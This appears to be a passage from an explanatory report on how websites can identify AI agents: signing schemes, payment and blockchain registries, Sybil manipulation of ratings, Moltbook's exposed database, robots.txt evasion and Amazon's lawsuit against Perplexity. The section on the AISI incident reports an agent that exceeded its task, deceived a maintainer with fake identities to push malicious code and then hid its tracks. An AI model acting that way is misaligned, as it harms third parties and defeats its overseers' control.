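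*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends that before acting on an agent's request, a service should check the operator's signature, check that the user's permission is still valid and covers this exact action, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the user. These limits matter most when an agent works inside the user's ordinary browser, where it may carry no evidence that it is an agent.

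A signed permission protects the fan as well as the seller. If someone hijacked the assistant and told it to buy fifty tickets, the seller could see that the fan had allowed only two. But the permission doesn't show that the fan is a distinct person. A reseller with 1,000 accounts can sign 1,000 valid permissions, unless each must also carry a personhood credential.

Web Bot Auth leaves permissions to other standards. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent uses a browser run by another company, and both the agent and the browser company sign the request. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

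Payment networks offer another way to tie an agent to an identity. In October 2025, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built two programmes, the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay, on the same signing method. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank have since completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. A card is harder to replace than a domain because banks normally check a customer's identity before issuing one. The seller may not learn the buyer's legal name, but the bank knows it, and a disputed payment gives both a reason to investigate.

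One person can hold several payment cards, and thieves can use stolen ones. Sites also see a card only at checkout, so card checks don't stop agents that copy pages, guess passwords or hold tickets in a basket without buying them.

Registries try to cover more of the picture. The proposal from Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, records four things about an agent on a blockchain: a fingerprint of its model, a profile of how it behaves, its cryptographic key, and a signed permission from its owner. In their example, Alice lets a trading agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, so that she can cancel the agent's permission first. A cancellation takes about 20 blocks to become final:

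time to cancel = (64 − 20) × 12 seconds ≈ 9 minutes

This is much faster than waiting up to a day for sites to drop a stolen Web Bot Auth key, but Alice has to notice the problem within those nine minutes.

The model fingerprint is a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. It shows which model the operator registered, but not which one is running, because outsiders would need the secret weights to check. The registry therefore looks for changes in behaviour. In the example, the agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds and the registry allows a difference of 45 milliseconds. A replacement model that took 280 milliseconds would trigger an alert, while one that took 230 would pass unless its behaviour differed in some other way. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a careful operator could swap models and stay within every limit.

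Ramil and colleagues prove a theorem on "Sybil and impersonation resistance", but it covers only impersonation. It shows that an attacker without an agent's private key has almost no chance of passing as that agent. They rely on the blockchain's registration fee to stop one party from registering thousands of agents, and they expect the fee to be prohibitive at large scale. They don't give a figure for it, and elsewhere they assume that attackers can register valid identities at negligible cost. Their registry can show which owner is responsible for an agent's losses, but it can't make a pseudonymous owner pay more than the deposit.

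| Anchor | What it shows | What it leaves open | How to get a fresh identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Control of a key tied to a domain | User, model and intentions | Use a new domain or subdomain |
| Hashed User ID | The same account with one operator | Whether one person has several accounts | Open another account with the operator |
| Signed permission | What a user allowed | Whether the user is a distinct person | Sign from another user account |
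| Payment card | A card from a bank that knows its customer | Anything before checkout | Get another card |
| Blockchain registry | Control of a registered key | Which model is really running | Pay another registration fee |

### How email and phone companies fared with signatures

Email went through much the same change in the 2000s. Anyone could put any sender's name on a message, so the industry introduced two checks. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key the domain's owner published. DKIM is very close in design to Web Bot Auth.

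Spammers were among the early adopters of email signing. They could not sign mail as a bank, but they could register their own domains and sign from those. The signature on such a spam message is valid because the message did come from the spammer's domain.

Spam filters therefore give a signature little credit by itself. The filter on the IETF's mailing lists adds up points for each message and treats anything that scores 5 or more as spam. The headers of an email that Sarah McKenna sent to the Web Bot Auth list in November 2025 show how it judged one legitimate message. It added 0.1 because the message had a DKIM signature, then took off 0.1 because the signature was valid and another 0.2 because it matched the sender's domain in two places:

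effect of the signature = 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.2

The filter subtracted only 0.001 from a message's spam score for passing SPF, but 1.9 for content that resembled legitimate mail. A spam message that scored 6 on everything else would still score 5.8 with a perfect signature, and the filter would stop it.

Signatures made a bigger difference to impersonation. A criminal posing as a bank can no longer count on a message from the bank's exact domain getting through, because the receiver can see that the signature is missing or wrong. The criminal can still register a similar-looking domain and sign from that, but that domain starts without the bank's record. Signatures also let the filter keep a record for each domain with little risk that other people's forgeries will affect it.

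Phone companies in the United States adopted a similar system, called STIR/SHAKEN, because callers were faking their caller ID numbers. The company that originates a call signs the call and states how much it knows about the caller. Level A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. Level B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the number, and level C means it knows only where the call entered its network.

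Large phone companies now sign most of their calls. TNS (2026), which sells protection against robocalls (automated calls), found that 85% of the traffic between the largest US carriers in 2025 carried a signature, and that 93% of the signed traffic was at level A:

share of all traffic signed at level A = 0.85 × 0.93 ≈ 79%

Only 17.5% of traffic between smaller carriers carried a signature. Many of these carriers still use older equipment, and TNS reports that illegal callers hide their campaigns in these networks. A missing signature is little evidence about a call there, because more than four-fifths of the calls lack one. Websites have a similar problem with agents as long as most visitors, human or automated, send unsigned requests.

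Americans still received just over 4.25 billion robocalls in June 2026, or about 140 million a day, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). YouMail sells call blocking, and its total includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so it does not measure fraud.

Many unwanted calls also have valid signatures. A caller can rent real numbers from a phone company, which can then truthfully sign the calls at level A. TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, tracks signed robocalls each month, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that signed robocalls at each level had mostly held steady. According to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*, TNS found that level A signatures now give less assurance that a call is legitimate, partly because of weaknesses in how smaller carriers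 sign calls.

But a signature does identify the phone company that vouched for a call, which helps investigators trace an illegal call to its source. It also helps regulators, who can keep a record on each phone company but not on every number a robocaller might rent. The signed calls behind TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) came from only 1,557 companies.

US regulators are now trying to use those records. In May 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) to cut off providers that enable illegal calls and to raise the standards for each level of signature. In September, it proposed a scorecard of how well each provider deals with illegal robocalls, according to Keith's *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (2026).

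Websites could hold agent operators responsible in the same way, by recording how each operator handles complaints about its users. A company with millions of customers would then have a strong reason to remove the bad ones, because it could lose access itself. The record would have much less effect on an operator whose only investment in its name was a $10 domain.

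## What has happened where new identities cost agents almost nothing?

Some systems offer agents identities that cost much less than a $10 domain. In early 2026, a public registry let anyone list or rate an agent for the price of a blockchain transaction, and a social network for agents let anyone create unlimited accounts for free. In July, an agent in a security test set up fake identities without being told to and used them to pressure a stranger.

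### A registry that anyone can join

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording AI agents and their ratings on public blockchains, so that one agent can look up another before paying it. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. The standard defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file, which should describe the agent and list its services.
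- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each rating has a score and a label for what it measures, such as uptime.
- The validation registry would hold independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not yet running on these blockchains in mid-May.

An owner can sell an agent's number. The ratings belong to the number, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to May 13.

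| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
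| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registries held 173,473 agents, but only about 12,000 had a valid file listing at least one service. That number may be too high, because the researchers counted declared services without testing whether they worked. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never had a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but the files were often copies. One description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on that blockchain.

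Agents can be registered in bulk for honest reasons. Nookplot, a platform on Base, registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses, which may belong to different customers. Someone might also reserve a name before building the agent. Still, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are at work, and an even worse measure of how many parties are behind them.

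### What a fraction of a cent buys

The reputation registry's one rule against cheating is that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it. The rule applies only to the addresses registered for that agent, so an owner can get around it by opening another wallet (a blockchain account). One extra wallet is enough, because the registry doesn't limit how often a wallet can rate the same agent. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

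The registry's built-in summary is a plain average. If scores could not go above 100, the number of perfect ratings needed to lift an agent to a target score would be

extra ratings = existing ratings × (target − current average) ÷ (100 − target)

An agent with four ratings averaging 75 would need six new ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, which would cost about 1.6 cents on Base. Among ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one new rating to reach 90.

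Their figure for the median cost of manipulation, between $0.0027 and $0.055, is therefore the transaction fee for a single rating and excludes the cost of registering an agent or funding a new wallet. Multiplying it by 1,000 gives the cost of 1,000 ratings, which could all come from the same reviewer, not the cost of 1,000 reviewers.

In reality the registry doesn't cap scores at 100, or at any number that matters. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would cancel them all:

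new average = (1,552 × 99.9 − 155,045) ÷ 1,553 ≈ 0

A competitor could therefore destroy a good record as cheaply as an owner could invent one. Averages can also be misleading without an attacker, because reviewers use the score for different things. On Base, 764 scores were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue amounts. Some reviewers used a five-point scale while others scored out of 100 under the same label.

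An owner whose agent has a bad record can register it again under a new number or move it to another blockchain, since each blockchain keeps its own ratings. Xiong and colleagues found no correlation between the BNB Smart Chain and Base scores of 159 agents rated on both.

Agents had little money to gain by cheating. Agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace to them had received a median total of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a rating, but it includes all traced payments, and the study did not test whether a better score brought in more customers, so the ratio does not show the profit from manipulation. The true totals may be higher because many payments went to shared accounts, which the researchers excluded.

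### How reliable are the flags?

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing each reviewer's wallet back to whoever first funded it. A new wallet needs some currency to pay its first transaction fee, so somebody has to send it some. The researchers treated reviewers with a common source as one group. They left out sources that were smart contracts, which are programs running on a blockchain, because unrelated people may use the same one.

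This method can flag honest people. Two strangers who buy currency from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's wallet, which would make them look like partners. A platform that gives each new customer a little currency could cause the same mistake. The study does not describe removing exchange wallets or checking a sample of flagged reviewers against other evidence of who controlled them.

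The method would also miss coordinated reviewers if their operator funded each wallet from a different source or used a smart contract. In a separate analysis, the researchers traced 80 reviewers on Base to one operator who had funded them through a contract. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never made another transaction.

How reviewers behaved is better evidence than who funded them, at least for the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings:

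share of all ratings on BNB Smart Chain = 21,863 ÷ 29,444 ≈ 74%

The twenty reviewers gave a score of 70 in 73% of cases and wrote 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours, which twenty independent customers would be very unlikely to do. The share of reviewers who were coordinated is uncertain, but a very small number of parties clearly wrote most of the ratings on that blockchain.

It is harder to say how much of this was fraud. A monitoring service that used several wallets to check thousands of agents would leave a similar trail, and many of the labels on Base concern risk checks. For agents with other ratings left, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. If all the flagged reviewers had been selling praise, scores should have fallen on all three chains.

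The ratings on Ethereum look the most like deliberate inflation. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents there that had a valid file and offered a service, which are the agents a customer might hire. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered those agents' scores by a median of 16 points.

### Payment proofs that nobody checked

Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent they are rating, which should make false reviews more expensive. Hardly any ratings included this proof: 770 on Base, two on Ethereum and none on BNB Smart Chain.

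Payment proofs did not help separate honest reviewers from the rest. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a payment proof and 92.6% of those without one. The only two proofs on Ethereum also came from flagged reviewers. The registry never checks the proofs, so a reviewer can put anything in the proof field.

Many of the proofs on Base referred to a real payment, but the payment record doesn't show which agent the customer was hiring. Of the 669 proofs that gave a payment's reference number, 668 led to the same escrow account, which holds customers' money for many different agents until the work is done.

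Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments that reviewers had not mentioned. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer that x402, the payment system for agents, uses, and they gave 5.1% of the ratings. A few of the others may have paid from a different wallet, but most of the ratings probably came from reviewers who had never bought anything from an agent.

### Would the proposed fixes work?

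The researchers recommend six changes, which they have not built or tested:

1. Hide agents that don't pass a standard test of whether they are live.
2. Fix a unit and range for each label, and compare only scores with the same label.
3. Replace the average with a median or something similar, and limit each reviewer's influence.
4. Require evidence of a real payment or task, and check it.
5. Make influence cost more when more money depends on the score, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose.
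6. Count by principal instead of by address, grouping wallets that share a funder or a verified identity.

A median would protect popular agents much better than unknown ones. To control it, an attacker has to outnumber the honest ratings, which would take 1,553 false ratings for the most-rated agent. But the average rated agent on Base had only 4.3 ratings. If four honest reviewers had rated an agent, five false ratings would be enough:

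cost of controlling the median = 5 × $0.0027 ≈ 1.4 cents

If each reviewer could leave only one rating, the attacker would also have to fund five wallets, which would add a little to the cost.

Checking payments would help more, but an owner can use a second wallet to buy from their own agent and get the money back, minus fees. If the payment system kept 5%, faking $100 of business would cost the owner $5. That is far more than a fraction of a cent, but still small compared with $100 of real business.

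Counting by principal addresses this problem, since all the owner's wallets would count as one, but it is hard to tell which wallets are theirs. Grouping wallets by their funder works on people who haven't tried to hide the connection, and they would have a reason to hide it as soon as the registry used it against them. A verified identity would be harder to fake, but requiring one would bring back the problems of rented identities and exclusion found in proof of personhood.

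The standard's specification does warn that a plain average is open to Sybil attacks. Under the specification, users should choose which reviewers to count, and outside services are expected to work out which ones deserve trust. At least one project, Helixa, already calculates its own scores for agents on Base. The study covers only the registry's first 15 weeks, when little money was at stake and the expected system for judging reviewers did not exist. It is good evidence of what unfiltered ratings look like when they cost almost nothing, but it can't show how the market will look once buyers have more to lose.

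### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

On Moltbook, agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts. The site became famous at the end of January 2026, when it advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, marvelled that the agents were "self-organizing".

On January 31, researchers at Wiz, which sells cloud security, found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. A security researcher named Jameson O'Reilly found the same fault independently. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only about 17,000 owners:

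agents per owner = 1,500,000 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 88

Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. Extra accounts were useful to anyone who wanted a following, because they could vote to raise an agent's public score. One account in the database had 502,223 points but only 18 followers. Automated voters could have produced that score, though the figures don't prove they did.

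The ratio is an average, so it would be the same if every owner had 88 agents or if one owner had nearly all of them. The 17,000 owners are accounts, not verified people, so some people may have had several. The number of registrations also doesn't show how many of the agents ever posted. Wiz concluded that the network was largely people running fleets of bots. That is plausible, but the owner count alone can't establish who or what wrote the posts.

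People could also pose as agents on Moltbook, the reverse of the usual problem on websites. Posting as an agent took one ordinary web request, which a person could write by hand, and Moltbook had no way to check whether the sender was an agent. People may therefore have written some of the posts that visitors took as signs of a machine society.

This kind of impersonation would be hard to stop even on a well-run site. A site could set a test that only software can pass, such as answering a difficult question within a second, but a person could have an AI model answer it and then post their own words. An operator's signature wouldn't rule this out either, because it covers whatever the operator sends, including text that a person typed.

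The open database also exposed the secret token that each agent used to sign in, so anyone who found it could have taken over any account, including the best known. Wiz showed that it could edit other people's posts. Moltbook closed the last hole a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it, but nobody can be sure who wrote what before then.

Signing keys would have prevented some of this. Under a scheme like Web Bot Auth, a site needs only each agent's public key, which a thief can't use to impersonate the agent. An intruder who could change the database could still have altered posts or swapped one public key for another.

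Moltbook is weak evidence about how agents behave when a site tries to control them, because it had hardly any controls. Its founder said AI had written all of the site's code.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

A person with a simple script could have produced everything found in the registry and on Moltbook, so neither shows that an agent chose to create false identities. An agent did make that choice in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

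According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was measuring how well agents could attack simulated computer networks, in 122 attempts with seven models. To test the models' full abilities, it had the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, and it left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools.

In ten of the attempts, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, which were not part of the task. Claude Mythos 5, which had struggled with CAPTCHAs before reaching PyPI in a separate incident, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

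In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It looked up the project's maintainers, then carried out a Sybil attack by creating several fake identities and using them to press one maintainer to accept the code. Later in the same task, when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered whitewashing, which means carrying on under a new identity.

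Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had not prohibited deception either, because it did not think models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge legitimately. But agents broke the rules in other attempts when they had everything they needed.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. Anyone keeping a careful record of each account would have unknowingly combined the actions of different agents. These agents all had the same principal, so a record tied to the principal would still have been accurate.

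The attack failed because the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened the code only inside an isolated system. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and they stopped all the attempts within an hour of the alert. GitHub helped remove what the agent had left behind. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but it said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being careful.

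Fake supporters are useful only where a decision depends on the number of supporters. The maintainer could judge the code directly, so it mattered little whether one account or five supported it. A project that accepted any change with three approvals would have been far more vulnerable. Ratings, votes and reviews are also far more vulnerable, because people treat the number of accounts as evidence.

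The incident also raises a problem for deterrence. Newcomer dues and deposits rely on the assumption that whoever decides to cheat will be harmed by losing an identity. Here the agent decided to cheat, but its principal, AISI, had to investigate, inform GitHub and contact the others affected. A ban would have delayed the agent only by the time needed to open another account. Penalizing the principal can still work, but only by giving it a reason to supervise its agents more closely.

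### How much can one test show?

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 attempts, or 21%, but that rate is not an estimate of how often agents would behave this way elsewhere. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. The attempts were not independent, because later agents picked up accounts and messages from earlier ones. AISI had also switched off safeguards that the public versions of these models have, and it knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

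It is also unclear whether the agent understood that the people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes replaying the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, so the problem is probably not unique to Mythos 5.

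AISI has since begun adding finer internet access controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. These measures restrict what AISI's own agents can reach, but they don't help a maintainer who receives messages from five new accounts work out whether they come from five people, one person or somebody else's agent.

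## Why would an agent identify itself if it can pass as a person?

Web Bot Auth works only if operators choose to sign their agents' requests. Some agents can already pass as people, like the one that used a telecoms company's websites through what looked like an ordinary browser. Whether an operator declares such an agent depends largely on how websites treat declared agents.

### When declaring pays

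An operator gains by declaring its agent when

value of declared access − cost of being blocked or charged > value of undeclared access − (chance of being caught × loss if caught)

Suppose that an assistant company earns $1 for each order its agent places with the ticket seller. If the agent hides and the seller catches it, the company loses that dollar and spends another $2 compensating its customer. With a 10% chance of being caught, a hidden visit is worth

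$1 − (0.1 × $3) = $0.70

If the seller blocks every declared agent, a declared visit earns the company nothing, and it does better by hiding. If the seller improved its detector until it caught more than a third of hidden agents, hiding would lose money. But declaring would still earn nothing, so the company would stay away rather than declare its agent.

If the seller lets declared agents skip its CAPTCHAs and look up seats directly, more orders go through, and a declared visit is worth $1.20. The table compares these policies with two in which the seller charges a fee.

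| Policy towards declared agents | A declared visit earns | Better choice if the seller catches 10% of hidden agents | Better choice if it catches 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block them all | $0 | Hide | Hide |
| Charge 20 cents for ordinary access | $0.80 | Declare | Hide |
| Give faster access, free | $1.20 | Declare | Declare |
| Give faster access for 20 cents | $1.00 | Declare | Declare |

The better agents get at passing for people, the less the seller can charge those that identify themselves. When the detection rate drops from 10% to 2%, the highest fee the company would pay falls from 30 cents to 6 cents for ordinary access and from 50 cents to 26 cents for faster access.

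An honest operator might declare its agent anyway, out of principle or fear of a lawsuit. But its customers would soon notice that its assistant couldn't buy tickets while a competitor's could. Blocking declared agents therefore gives honest operators a reason to hide theirs, and it doesn't stop ticket resellers' bots, which wouldn't declare themselves anyway.

When honest assistants hide, the seller's detector also becomes less useful. Suppose 900 honest assistants and 100 hostile bots visit. If the honest ones declare themselves, any undeclared bot the seller detects is hostile. If the honest ones all hide too, and the detector catches both kinds equally often, nine out of ten agents it catches work for ordinary customers.

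### Asking bots to stay away

The oldest test of voluntary honesty on the web is robots.txt, the file a site uses to ask bots to stay away. Sites list bots in it by name, which gives operators a reason to avoid using a recognisable name, since a site can't write a rule for a particular bot that identifies itself as Chrome.

Compliance with robots.txt varies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier research in which the major AI companies' crawlers generally complied, but AI bots as a whole complied only moderately. TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing, reports more violations. Its *State of the Bots* (2025) found that about 13% of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. According to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, the share was about 30% by the end of the year, and 42% for ChatGPT-User,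 which fetches pages for ChatGPT users.

TollBit also saw a 336% rise in sites blocking AI bots over the year to mid-2025. That is consistent with blocking encouraging evasion, but doesn't prove it, because a bot that never reads robots.txt will break more rules as more sites put pages off limits, even if its behaviour stays the same.

Much of the disagreement is about bots that fetch a page because a person has just asked a question. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to these visits, and the AI search company Perplexity takes the same position. Google says its own user-triggered bots generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it. PPC Land (2026) reports that TollBit counts every visit to a forbidden page as a violation, whatever the operator's policy. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of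 the European sites whose robots.txt files named it.

Those figures may make the more open operators look worse. More sites forbid ChatGPT-User than any other bot of its type, so it has more rules to break. Only 9% of European sites forbid Claude-User, Anthropic's equivalent. And TollBit, like any detector, can count only the bots it identifies.

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) looked for scrapers that don't identify themselves by matching unique strings on test websites with chatbots' answers. The content that reached one chatbot, Solar, had gone to visitors that identified themselves as Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge. Other chatbots seemed to get pages from search engines, so blocking an AI company's own bot might not have kept the content out of its chatbot's answers.

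### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers whenever a site blocked them. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, forbade all bots in robots.txt, and blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers.

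Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, other visitors arrived claiming to be Chrome on a Mac. It said these visitors used addresses outside Perplexity's published range and changed them when blocked. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones, so between 11% and 23% of the requests were undeclared. In the same test, ChatGPT's bot stopped when robots.txt disallowed it or when it reached a block page. Four months later, OpenAI edited its documentation to remove the promise that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt.

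According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for the 3 to 6 million requests that came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also argued that reading pages to answer users' questions, as its assistant does, is different from scraping. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* quotes a Perplexity statement saying that Cloudflare's systems could not tell legitimate assistants from real threats.

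Perplexity's reply could be right about the volume and still not explain the test result, because even a few thousand requests through BrowserBase would be enough to read Cloudflare's new domains after the declared bots had failed. Perplexity is right that Cloudflare's staff triggered those visits by asking questions, as any user might. But one of the two bots Cloudflare had blocked was Perplexity-User, which exists to make that kind of visit, so Cloudflare had clearly refused such visits.

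Cloudflare sells bot detection and benefits from stories like this one. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic. If every BrowserBase customer had signed its requests, Cloudflare and Perplexity could have checked the signatures to settle whose traffic it was.

### How many agents identify themselves?

The latest AI Agent Index covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched public documents for what each developer said about identification:

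| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how they access websites | 16 |
| Publish a stable name and address range that sites can check | 7 |
| Use a name like Chrome's and a home or local address | 6 |
| Sign their requests cryptographically | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

Browser Use goes further than silence and advertises that its agent browses "like a human".

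Staufer and colleagues based these counts on public documents and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose what they are even if this isn't in their documents. Thirteen of the 30 automate work inside companies, and some of those may rarely visit outside websites. Since the study, Google and Amazon have begun signing some of their agents' requests.

An agent can send a Chrome-like name without trying to disguise itself. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that many agents run in browsers built on Chromium, so they send the same generic name as a person using that browser. Signatures in voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth protect the agents that use them from impersonators, so *FP-Agent* goes too far in concluding that these schemes are ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves.

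### Amazon takes Perplexity to court

The best-known legal dispute over an undeclared agent concerns Comet, a browser that Perplexity released in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. According to the appeals court, the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string (the line in a request that names the software) that showed an agent was active. Amazon could have used that line to block the Assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked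 the Assistant.

In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of intentionally evading identification and thereby interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. It also complained that Perplexity's Comet made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add products to deliveries already on the way. Perplexity called the threat "bullying" and an attempt to stop people from using their own assistants (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

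Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, which kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop (Jones Day, 2026). Her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and told the company to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

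On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), turns on who "accesses" Amazon's computers:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so legally it is a tool.
2. To access a computer means to enter it. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The user's browser does that, and Perplexity sees only what the browser has already received.
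3. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Sending instructions to the Assistant doesn't by itself put Perplexity inside Amazon's servers.

The court said the Power Ventures decision had assumed access without discussing it. It noted that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so judges should resolve real ambiguity against liability. If Perplexity were violating the CFAA, customers who used Comet could be guilty of helping it do so. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and said an injunction would limit consumer choice.

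Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint, which now alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company told the Ninth Circuit. Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

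### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself, or whether Comet's visits were authorised. Perplexity could still be liable under other laws, and the result could change if new evidence shows that it controls the Assistant more closely.

The court also said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could require customers to use only agents that identify themselves, and close the accounts of those who don't comply. But it would have to detect the hidden agents, and it would be penalizing its own customers.

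The reasoning may protect local agents more than cloud agents, because it depends on the user's own browser contacting Amazon, and a cloud agent visits from its operator's computers. ChatGPT Agent runs in the cloud and signs its requests, so it might have a weaker defence than Comet, which runs locally and did not identify itself. Local agents are also harder to detect.

For those agents, the ruling reduces the expected loss from hiding. In the ticket example, suppose $2 of the $3 loss was legal costs that the company no longer expects to pay. With a 10% chance of being caught, a hidden visit would then be worth 90 cents instead of 70.

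### Should a site treat an agent as its user?

Sites have good reasons to want to know when software is visiting. An agent can follow malicious instructions that a person would ignore, and a shop may have to deal with the resulting orders. Sites funded by advertising need people to see the ads. Agents can also make far more requests than a person could, and a site can't plan for agents it can't recognise. Amazon says it should be able to decide which outside software operates inside its customers' accounts.

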